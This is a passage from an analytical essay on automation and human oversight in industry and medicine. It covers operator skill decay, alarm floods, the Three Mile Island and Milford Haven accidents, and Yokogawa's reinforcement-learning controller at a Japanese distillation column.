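These results are compatible, because a pilot can lose some precision and still fly adequately. They also refine Bainbridge's premise about manual skill. In experienced people, the physical skill seems to fade slowly and only partially. The ability to work out where one is and what to do next may be more fragile. Turning the automation off for a few minutes may not exercise that ability, because a pilot can follow the guidance on a display by hand without planning any of the route.

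Neither study followed the same pilots before and after they began using automation. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in other ways, and 16 people are too few for a precise estimate.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The first measurements of operators' skill before and after the introduction of a learned system come from colonoscopy. In this examination, an endoscopist moves a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

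*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it at the end of 2021. After its introduction, the AI was on some days and off on others. The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

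This study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. For more than a third of patients, the records did not give the reason for the examination. The fall was largest in the centres that started with the highest rates, which would also happen if those rates had been high partly by chance.

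Examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3 per cent, which was also below the 28.4 per cent from before the software arrived, although this difference was not statistically significant. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection. If only the endoscopists' unassisted skill had changed, we would expect the assisted rate to be at least as high as the old one. Working with AI may have made them less careful both with and without it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials overstated AI's benefit because exposure to AI had already lowered the unassisted rates used for comparison.

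Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The endoscopists had 27.6 years of experience on average, and the researchers thought their skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. They suspected that the doctors had become less motivated and focused without the software. If so, performance could recover quickly, without the practice needed to rebuild a lost skill.

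Later studies have not found the same fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The study measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

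| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group improved while they had AI, but neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues note that their endoscopists had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish ones still used it on other days, so the harm may be temporary. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a centre where only half the examination rooms had AI, so the endoscopists kept switching between working with and without it. Their detection rate without AI did not decline over three years.

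Both later studies could have missed a loss of skill because they lasted long enough for endoscopists to improve through ordinary experience. This applies especially to the beginners in Norway, whose last phase came about two years after they joined. Three of those beginners also did 25 examinations or fewer in that phase. Okumura and colleagues' *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) concludes that the studies differ too much in length, participants and method to support a firm conclusion. The Polish result is a reason to investigate further, but the evidence so far does not show that AI erodes experienced endoscopists' skill in general.

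### What practice slows the loss, and what it costs

In the start-up experiments, performing the task again was the most reliable remedy. Frank and Kluge compared practice, a single unaided attempt, and half an hour of written exercises, such as putting the steps in order. All three helped to some extent with procedures that had a fixed order. When the steps depended on readings, students who had done only the written exercises produced almost no gas (0.6 litres on average). *Counteracting skill decay* (Kluge and Frank, 2014) had earlier found that knowledge exercises preserved knowledge but still allowed a moderate loss of skill. Companies should therefore choose a refresher based on whether operators will need to explain a procedure or perform it.

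Kluge and Frank describe such refreshers as inexpensive and easy to introduce. This is plausible for one half-hour session at a computer, but less so for a full programme. If a plant has 40 operators who each practise ten rare procedures for half an hour four times a year, the total is 800 hours, roughly half of one person's working year, before the cost of the simulator and its instructors. A large refinery could easily justify this if it prevented one bad start-up, but a small plant might have to limit practice to its three or four most dangerous procedures.

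Simulators vary widely in price, and the right one depends on the skill being taught. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, while fast and accurate reactions required a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, but trainers can present faults unfamiliar to the operators so that they practise finding the cause. Bainbridge thought it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

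Refresher training is well established in aviation and shipping, but the chemical industry has no comparable standard, according to *What should I do now?*, a study of such training for chemical workers.

Operators can also practise on the real process instead of a simulator. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, though she expected some readers to find the idea laughable. This keeps operators familiar with the current plant, but it may slightly reduce output or quality. They would also mainly practise normal running, since no manager would create a dangerous fault for practice.

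*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, makes a similar proposal for medicine, recommending periodic "AI-off" practice. Turning AI off could harm patients. A meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, so about eight more patients in every 100 examined without it would have all their adenomas missed. The risk would be much lower with doctors like the experienced Norwegians, whose results did not improve with AI.

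The Polish study also casts doubt on whether working without AI some of the time is enough to preserve skill. After AI was introduced, the endoscopists still did almost half of their examinations without it, far more than any AI-off scheme is likely to require. If AI caused the fall in detection, frequent unassisted work did not prevent it. Doctors might also need feedback on what they missed, which an ordinary examination without AI does not give them.

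## Whether operators can intervene in time

To prevent harm, operators need enough time to act as well as skill and authority. An operator who needs half an hour to trace a fault has no effective control over one that ruptures a vessel in ten minutes.

### The time condition

An intervention takes five steps. The operator notices the deviation, diagnoses its cause, chooses a remedy and carries it out, and then the process takes time to respond. If T is the time from the start of the deviation to the harm, the intervention succeeds only if

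t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(choose) + t(act) + t(respond) < T

In one invented example, a cooling valve sticks half shut and the temperature of a large reactor climbs by a steady 0.2 °C a minute. The batch spoils at 12 °C above the set point, so T is 60 minutes. The alarm sounds at 3 °C above the set point, after 15 minutes. In a second invented example, a reaction runs away because heat speeds it up, which releases more heat. The excess temperature starts at 1 °C and doubles every minute. The vessel fails when the excess reaches 64 °C, so T is six minutes. The alarm sounds at 8 °C, after three minutes.

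| Step (invented times, in minutes) | Slow drift | Runaway reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, including the wait for the alarm | 16 | 3 |
| Diagnose | 10 | 1.5 |
| Choose | 3 | 0.5 |
| Act | 6 | 0.5 |
| Process responds | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 6.5 |
| Time before harm | 60 | 6 |

The operator saves the slow batch with ten minutes to spare, but only if the first diagnosis is right. Choosing and applying a wrong remedy, then waiting to see that it has failed, would add 24 minutes, and the batch would spoil. Operators who confirm a diagnosis by trying the remedy, as with the cavitating pump, therefore need time for a second attempt. Even with the right diagnosis, some attempts could be too slow. If the total time averaged 50 minutes with a standard deviation of ten, about one attempt in six would take more than an hour.

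In the runaway reaction, half the available time has passed when the alarm sounds, although the temperature has risen through only an eighth of its margin. A stronger vessel that could withstand 128 °C would give the operator only one more minute, whereas doubling the margin in the slow process would add an hour. Setting the alarm at 4 °C instead of 8 °C would also add a minute, enough to bring the total below six minutes. For faults this fast, engineers usually prefer an automatic trip, which stops the process without waiting for anyone to find the cause.

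Tight coupling shortens T, and a controller that hides a fault, as with the leaking tank, lengthens the time it takes to notice.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

The psychologist Norman Mackworth measured how attention fades in experiments he published in 1948. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16 per cent of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Control-room operators have more varied work, so Mackworth's figures are a poor guide to how much they would miss, but on a quiet night shift they too must stay alert for rare signals.

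Ron McLeod, a retired human-factors specialist who spent ten years in the oil and gas industry, gives an example from his own driving of why it can be hard to intervene in time. His book *Transitioning to Autonomy* (2026) is about the change from doing a task to supervising a machine that does it. He told Knowable Magazine that he had taught supervisory control at Shell but first experienced the change himself in 2022, when he acquired a car that could drive itself. Nobody trained him to use that function. On a road near his home with a limit of 70 miles an hour, drivers have to slow to 40 for a sharp bend. He knew about the bend, but he didn't know whether the car would account for it, or for ice.

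McLeod's account shows why reliable automation is hard to supervise even for someone who is paying attention. Suppose the car normally starts to brake 150 metres before the bend. Slowing from 70 to 40 miles an hour takes about 110 metres at a fairly gentle 3 metres per second squared. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake has 40 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to react. Braking twice as hard would extend this to about three seconds. A driver who brakes early every time avoids the wait but makes no use of the automation.

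Earlier studies of whether partial automation makes drivers less attentive had mixed findings, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, and others found that supervising it was about as demanding as driving. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (2019) surveys possible remedies, and the first two are to avoid giving people the supervising role or to reduce it.

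Operators need situation awareness as well as attention. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, defined it as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An operator can perceive without understanding, for example by reading every gauge correctly but misdiagnosing the fault. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expect situation awareness to be harder to maintain in new reactors, which will be highly automated. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues argue in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* that operators will need new kinds of information to maintain it.

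Too much information causes a different problem. Hallsworth points out in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that one person can be understimulated and overstimulated on the same day, and that the two conditions need almost opposite remedies. A plant operator may go from one to the other in less than a minute when the alarms start.

McLeod also asks who is in control when a machine makes the decisions. Noticing a mistake does little good if people are unsure who may correct it. At Wimbledon in 2025, an automated system made all the line calls for the first time. In one match it failed to call a ball that was clearly out, and the umpire had the point replayed.

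### How many alarms are real

Alarms are meant to make constant watching unnecessary, but even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system checks a process 100,000 times, and the process is faulty in 100 of those checks. If the system detects 95 per cent of faulty states and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal ones, it will produce about 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

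| | Checks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Process faulty | 100 | 95 |
| Process normal | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9 per cent, are real. If each alarm takes three minutes to check, operators spend 55 hours finding 95 faults, or about 35 minutes per fault. They may well start to acknowledge alarms without checking them, which saves time on false alarms but delays the response to real faults.

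Catching every fault would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 9.1 per cent, while reducing false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent of normal checks would raise it to 49 per cent. Engineers could also require two independent sensors to agree. Both would raise a false alarm in only one normal check in 10,000, so 90 per cent of alarms would be real. However, the system would miss about ten faults in 100 instead of five, because both sensors would detect a fault only 90 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Sensors are also seldom fully independent, since the same dirt or power failure can affect both.

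An alarm is more likely to be real when faults are more common. If the plant is already upset and a fault is present at one check in 20, 83 per cent of alarms from the original system are real. Operators who learned to doubt alarms on quiet days will doubt them too much when the plant is upset. Engineers can give operators more time to respond to a fast fault by setting the alarm to sound earlier, but the benefit is limited because this usually causes more false alarms, so a smaller share of alarms are real.

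Industry guidance addresses the number of alarms as well as their accuracy. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, advises in its Publication 191 that an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable in steady operation, while more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. The American standard ISA-18.2 has a similar target of about six an hour for each operator. It treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood, and recommends that a plant spend less than 1 per cent of the time in flood.

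If each alarm takes three minutes to handle, ten alarms take half an hour, so an operator cannot handle each one separately even at the threshold of an alarm flood. Operators cope because many alarms in a flood share a cause, but they must first recognise it.

### An alarm flood in a simulated plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested what helps people respond to alarms. They asked 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults, and analysed the results of 87. In the hardest fault, the cooling failed in the heat-recovery section and set off a flood of alarms. Participants could not repair the cooling from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a field operator was assumed to have fixed it.

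One group worked with an ordinary alarm system. A second had a system that filtered out the less important alarms, and a third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth had all of this plus an AI system that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and listed the steps to take.

Nearly all participants managed the easiest fault. In the intermediate fault, AI advice made them faster, and the estimated chance of success rose from 69 per cent with no support to 91 per cent with full support. Two statistical models gave different estimates of the chance of success in the hardest fault.

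| Support in the hardest fault | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms | 22% | 31% |
| Filtered alarms | 52% | 38% |
| Filtered alarms, procedures on screen | 36% | 43% |
| All of these and AI advice | 31% | 45% |

AI advice left people worse off than filtered alarms alone according to the first model, but best off according to the second. The second model treats the four groups as equal steps on one scale, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise whether or not there was one. The direct comparisons are more informative, and they show that filtering the alarms reduced errors significantly (p = 0.034), while the effects of adding screen procedures and then AI advice could have been due to chance. With just over 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of either addition.

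Amazu and colleagues also tried to predict failures from records that a real control room already keeps, such as how many alarms sounded and how many displays the operator opened. The Bayesian network classified 89.5 per cent of cases correctly, but a model that always predicted success would have been right in about 72 per cent, because that is how often people succeeded. The network identified 78 per cent of the failures, and 84 per cent of its warnings were correct.

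The number of alarms best predicted failure, but it may partly be a result of failure, since the researchers counted alarms over the whole run and an overheating reactor sets off more of them. A model for live use would have to predict failure from the first few minutes alone. When the researchers added questionnaire responses, participants' ratings of their own situation awareness and workload predicted failure, and the alarm count dropped out of the model.

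The time participants took to make their first move, switching the affected equipment between automatic and manual, had no detectable connection with success. If noticing the problem had been the main difficulty, those who moved first should have done better. Once participants had noticed it, what they did next mattered more than how soon they began. However, people in an experiment expect something to go wrong, so noticing was easier for them than for an operator hours into a quiet shift.

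### Does more automation make failures worse?

If automation takes operators out of the process, operators of more automated systems should cope worse when the automation fails. Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given function or took over a later one, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. They called the expected pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

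Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment by level of automation and by performance, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau ranges from −1 (more automation always goes with worse performance) to +1 (more automation always goes with better performance).

| What the experiments measured | Average tau |
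|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked (16 experiments) | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down (9 experiments) | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (11 experiments) | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it (12 experiments) | −0.24 |

More automation therefore improved routine performance but worsened performance after a failure. The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments comparing automation that only informs people with automation that also chooses an action, where the averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. The team advised designers to keep people involved in choosing actions if a return to manual control is a serious concern.

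The −0.90 calls for caution because only two of the six experiments in that group measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and one of her co-authors worked on both. Ranks also measure only how consistent an effect is, not how large. A tau of −0.34 could therefore mean a loss of seconds or of minutes, and whether the time condition is met depends on which it is. Most of the participants were students.

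Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning first raised the last point in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, which questions whether such data can guide the design of complex workplaces. Their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed, expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant, where a computer system carried out varying amounts of a test procedure for them. Operators with more automation did not manage faults any worse, and their situation awareness improved on the researchers' own measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers.

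Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, conceded that their meta-analysis had few studies of real operators in complex settings. But they objected that the automation in the simulator never failed. A valve in the plant failed while the computer system kept working, and there is no reason to expect a working aid to make people worse at handling a stuck valve. They noted that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance. The operators reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues called the lumberjack effect's relevance to real workplaces an open issue.

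Their main objection is right, but it also narrows their own claim. The plant can fail while the automation works, or the automation itself can fail. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, so it is not evidence that more automation makes operators worse at handling plant faults in general. At Three Mile Island, the operators would have done better to leave the automation alone.

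### Three Mile Island, 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was running at 97 per cent power on 28 March 1979. According to the President's Commission in *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the pumps that fed water to its steam generators began to stop 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m. Within two seconds the safety system had shut down the turbine. The reactor's cooling water could no longer shed its heat, so its temperature and pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let some of the water out, and the reactor shut itself down about eight seconds into the incident. The fuel had to stay under water because it keeps producing heat for days after a shutdown.

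When the pressure fell, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut. The light showed only that the valve was no longer receiving an electrical signal to open. Water kept escaping for more than two hours.

About two minutes in, emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. Operators had no instrument that measured the water level over the core, because the designers had not expected it to change. They judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the top of the cooling circuit, where the water was rising. The open valve was on top of this tank, so the escaping steam drew water up into it while the circuit as a whole was emptying. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because the pressure then becomes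 hard to control. Less than five minutes into the accident, they turned off one emergency pump and cut the other to a small fraction of its flow.

Some evidence contradicted the operators' belief. The pressure was falling while the water level rose, which the theory they had learned could not explain. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but the valve had leaked for weeks and they were used to high readings there. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were behind the panel, out of sight. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. At 6:22 a supervisor who had come in to help had a backup valve closed, which stopped the leak. By then part of the core was above the water, and later inspections found that about half the core had melted.

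The operators noticed the problem within seconds and acted within minutes, so quicker reactions would not have saved the core. They misdiagnosed the problem, and for well over an hour a correct diagnosis would have been enough to save it. The misdiagnosis also deprived them of the time that the emergency pumps would otherwise have provided. McLeod remarks that the plant would have made itself safe if they had done nothing. The Commission similarly concluded that the accident would have been minor if the emergency cooling had been left on.

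Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* summarises the Commission's main conclusion about Three Mile Island, that people caused the accident more than equipment did. The Commission criticised the plant's managers and the regulator as well as the operators, and it found fault with the operators' training, procedures and control room. The operators acted reasonably given what their instruments showed. Some nuclear designers have since followed a rule that a plant must protect itself without operator action for the first half-hour, which gives operators time to diagnose the problem before they act.

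### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and started a fire in one unit. Operators shut down much of the site but tried to keep the cracking unit, which turns heavy oil into petrol, running. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

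*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), describes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid was flowing into a distillation column and could not get out. As the column filled, liquid escaped through its relief valves into a drum on the line to the flare, which is meant to burn off gas. The drum overfilled, and liquid surged into a corroded outlet pipe that could not withstand the force.

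The operators believed that the column could drain, and they dealt with symptoms in several places as each appeared. Comparing the flows into and out of the column would have exposed the mistake. If 100 tonnes an hour enter a column and 60 leave, 40 tonnes accumulate every hour, whatever the valve display shows. But according to HSE, the screens did not give operators the overview of the process they needed.

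Alarms made it harder for the operators at Milford Haven to intervene in time. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.3 seconds. Shared equally, that is about 128 per operator in ten minutes, almost 13 times the current ISA-18.2 threshold for an alarm flood. Among these alarms, the operators missed the warning that the flare drum was too full. They also misjudged the valve, so they failed at both noticing and diagnosis, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island knew about the rising level but misread it.

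HSE also criticises the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Shutting down would have stopped more liquid from entering the column, and the operators could have done it without knowing which valve had stuck. They had about five hours, far longer than they would have needed. Operators who cannot find the cause of a problem can still prevent harm if the plant has a safe way to stop and someone decides in time to stop searching and shut it down.

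## Learned controllers in process plants

The operators at Milford Haven could have caught the false valve reading by comparing two flows. How easily people can catch a controller's mistake also depends on how the controller computes its commands. Many plants have PID loops and predictive controllers, which use a model of the process to plan ahead. A few now also have policies trained by reinforcement learning.

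### What people can inspect

A PID loop's command is the sum of three terms: the error, its sum over time and its rate of change, each multiplied by a constant. Anyone who has the three constants can calculate how much each term contributes to a command. Suppose a tank's level is 3 points below its set point and rising by 1 point a minute, the errors so far add up to 80, and the constants are 2, 0.5 and 4. The supply valve then opens to 6 + 40 − 4 = 42 per cent. If the second term is usually 30, the extra 10 points show that the tank has been losing more liquid than normal, so the operator has reason to check for a leak.

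PID loops don't suit every process. According to *AI Control Learning Service*, a product page from the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa, precise PID control becomes difficult when disturbances are large or when a control action takes a long time to have any effect. The benchmark reactor in *GP–RL–MPC* (2026), where substance A turns into the product B and then into an unwanted substance C, illustrates another difficulty. If the feed flows slowly, most of the B becomes C, and if it flows fast, most of the A leaves before reacting, so the concentration of B is highest at some flow in between. Opening the feed valve raises the concentration below that flow and lowers it above. A PID loop with fixed constants always responds to a low concentration by moving the valve in the same direction, so on the wrong side of the peak it increases the error.

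A predictive controller can avoid this mistake if its model includes the peak. At each step, the computer searches for the sequence of future moves that keeps every variable within its limits at the lowest cost, where

cost = sum of (predicted value − target)² + w · sum of (size of each move)²

The controller makes only the first move of its plan, then takes new measurements and plans again. Such controllers usually send set points to the PID loops below them instead of moving valves directly (Yokogawa, 2022).

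Operators can see from the predicted curves which limits are close, but a single move can be hard to explain because it depends on all the variables at once. For example, the controller may close a steam valve even though the column is too cold, because the model predicts that the pressure will reach its limit in 20 minutes. An engineer can test this explanation by relaxing the pressure limit in a copy of the controller and checking whether the valve still closes.

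Process engineers have long complained that operators switch off predictive controllers they do not understand. Sometimes the operators are right. Yokogawa describes experienced operators halting automatic control when sudden rain cools the plant, and notes that model-based controllers perform poorly when there are major changes in materials or machinery. But operators who can't follow the controller's calculation will struggle to tell when to switch it off and when an odd-looking move is correct.

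In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the results. It uses the rewards to gradually adjust a policy, a rule that turns readings into actions. According to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), this appeals to process engineers because a trained policy already assigns an action to every state, whereas a predictive controller has to compute a fixed sequence of moves, and that calculation often becomes too large once designers include random disturbances. However, a trained policy gives operators no forecast to look at, and it may consist of thousands of numbers, none of which represents a temperature, a delay or a limit.

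| | PID loop | Predictive controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people specify | Set point and three constants | Model, targets, limits and cost weights | Reward, simulator and permitted actions |
| What operators can see | Set point, measurement and command | The same, plus predictions and active limits | Readings and command |
| How an engineer can explain a command | Add up three terms | Repeat the calculation with one limit or target changed | Change the inputs and see how the command changes |

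### Opacity and its sources

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons a system can be opaque, meaning that people can't see why it produced a given output: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the nature of the model. A supplier that keeps its code secret could end the first kind of opacity by disclosing the code. Many operators lack the expertise to understand predictive controllers, but training can provide it. Neither disclosure nor training is enough for a large neural network, because the engineers who built it may be unable to explain why it opened a valve even though they can read every number in it.

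Engineers can check the decisions of some learned controllers by calculation. *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021) describes a learned policy for a benchmark reactor. The policy is an equation that engineers can write as a script in an ordinary industrial control system, and it adjusts the temperature set point of the existing controller. In one batch, it raised the set point to the maximum of 365 K to heat the reactor quickly, then cut it to the minimum after 100 seconds. An operator who saw 365 K when the recipe called for less might suspect a fault, but an engineer could put the readings into the equation to check that the policy had chosen that value. At four target temperatures, the policy reduced deviations from the target by 0.3 to 37.7 per cent.

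*GP–RL–MPC* describes another compromise, in which the computer still plans with a model of the reactor but a learned function estimates the long-term value of the state each move leads to. Engineers can inspect the model and the planned moves, but the reasons for the estimate are harder to inspect.

Sometimes both the controller and the process it runs are poorly understood. Yokogawa advertises that its AI can often find answers even where nobody has established a theory. This makes the AI useful for processes that engineers cannot model, but leaves them without a theory to check its answers against. Before AI, veteran operators set the valves in such processes partly by intuition they could not fully put into words, though a colleague could at least ask them what they were worried about.

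### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) in 2018. To use it, engineers first define the state, which is the set of readings the algorithm receives, and the actions it may take, such as opening a valve by one step. They then write a reward that scores the results. For a distillation column, an invented reward might be

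reward = −(error in the level)² − c · (steam used)

If letting the level drift by 4 points saves 10 units of steam, the drift lowers the reward by 16 and the saving raises it by 10·c. With c = 1, the algorithm learns to hold the level, and with c = 2 it learns to let it drift. In the announcement by Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning. Operators can discuss the reward even if they can't read the policy, because the reward sets how much steam a level error is worth.

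The learning method, dynamic policy programming, comes from a 2012 paper by Azar, Gómez and Kappen. It keeps a score for each action in each state and updates it as follows:

new score = old score − M(s) + r + γ·M(s′)

Here r is the reward and M(s) is the average score of the actions available in the current state, weighted towards the highest-scoring ones. M(s′) is the same average for the next state, and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score.

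Suppose a controller can open or close a valve by one step. Both actions start with a score of zero, and opening always earns 1 more than closing. If both actions lead to equally good states, the probability of opening rises from 50 per cent to 73, 88 and then 95 per cent over three updates. A method that always took the action that looked better would switch completely after the first update, even if a noisy sensor had caused the difference. The gradual change keeps learning stable when there are few samples.

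"Factorial" means that the algorithm splits each action into parts, such as the settings of individual valves, and scores them separately. Ten valves with five settings each have 9,765,625 joint settings, but only 50 individual settings to score. Separate scores are less suited to cases where the best setting for one valve depends on what another valve does at the same moment. The kernel measures how similar two states are, which lets the algorithm estimate scores in a new state from those in similar states it has already encountered. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) tested a closely related algorithm, with a faster approximation of the kernel, on a commercial simulator of a whole chemical plant.

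Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that FKDPP needs only around 30 learning trials. Yokogawa also lists "explainable operation" among its benefits, but Yokogawa's 2022 announcement doesn't describe the explanations. An operator could not reconstruct from the screen a command that results from a weighted sum of similarities to past states.

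The trials take place in a simulator, so the policy can be no better than the simulator's model of the plant. For its first chemical plant, Yokogawa built the simulator from the plant's design information. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer procedure in which deep learning generates the simulator from two years of the plant's operating records. This saves engineering work, but two years of records may contain few or no serious faults. A policy trained in such a simulator could perform very well in ordinary conditions without having learned anything reliable about faults such as a stuck valve.

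Engineers then checked the model for the first plant against past data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. This kind of check is limited because the records contain only the plant's response to what the operators did at the time. Next, the engineers ran the model on live data. It proposed valve positions, and operators typed them into the control system by hand, so they could refuse any of them. One test at this stage was whether veteran operators were satisfied with the proposals. The engineers connected the model to the valves only after these checks.

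### The column at Yokkaichi

The plant was a synthetic rubber company's factory in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by JSR and later by ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible, and changes in the weather kept disturbing the balance. They adjusted two crucial valves by hand because the company had failed to automate them with either its ordinary control system or a predictive controller.

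For 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the FKDPP policy set the positions of those two valves directly, with no PID loop in between. The plant kept its emergency shutdown equipment and its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. The companies also planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. According to Yokogawa, people only had to monitor the process, and basically no intervention was necessary. Kanokogi said that the control room still needed staff, just as it does with PID control.

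In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team describes receiving several phone calls from operators during the 35 days. They asked whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators evidently had the means to stop it, but they seem to have been less sure that they had the authority or sufficient grounds to do so. Later they became comfortable with the AI, and the team said that people could learn new methods by watching it. It is harder to learn from watching when those methods will stop working.

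The veterans' approval during testing has a similar weakness. They can screen out moves they recognise as dangerous, but if part of the policy's advantage comes from moves that no expert would have chosen, their approval is not a good test of those moves.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023, after about a year of use. Yokogawa called this the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. The two companies report that the policy kept the column stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. The comparison is with people adjusting the valves by hand, so the figure doesn't show how much of the saving comes from reinforcement learning and how much from automation itself. A member of the production team pointed out that a person can't operate both valves at once.

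A year without problems is good evidence of everyday reliability, but weaker evidence about rare faults. A policy that caused a serious problem every 12 days on average would still have a 5 per cent chance of running for 35 days without one. Over a full year, a policy that caused one every four months on average would have the same chance. The trial therefore can't show how the policy would behave in an emergency that happens once in ten years.

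Yokogawa's accounts also differ on how well the policy works after changes to the plant. In the 2023 announcement, the company reports that the same model remained usable after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. But in a later account, it describes a new, more stable version that began operating in April 2022, after a shutdown. Unless these were different shutdowns, engineers had helped the policy adapt.

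One team member said that "if things go wrong, we can simply stop the AI" and return to normal operation. This is a real safeguard, but normal operation for these two valves meant adjusting them by hand. Stopping the AI, probably during a disturbance, gives that task back to operators who now rarely practise it and whose skills may have faded. The fallback would be stronger if operators regularly ran the column by hand or if the plant could hold it in a safe state.

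### From one column to a standard function

At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Aramco and Yokogawa used several FKDPP agents on a larger process, the removal of acid gases. An amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the natural gas, and steam then heats the solution to drive them off so the plant can reuse it. Too little amine or steam leaves impurities in the gas, while too much wastes energy.

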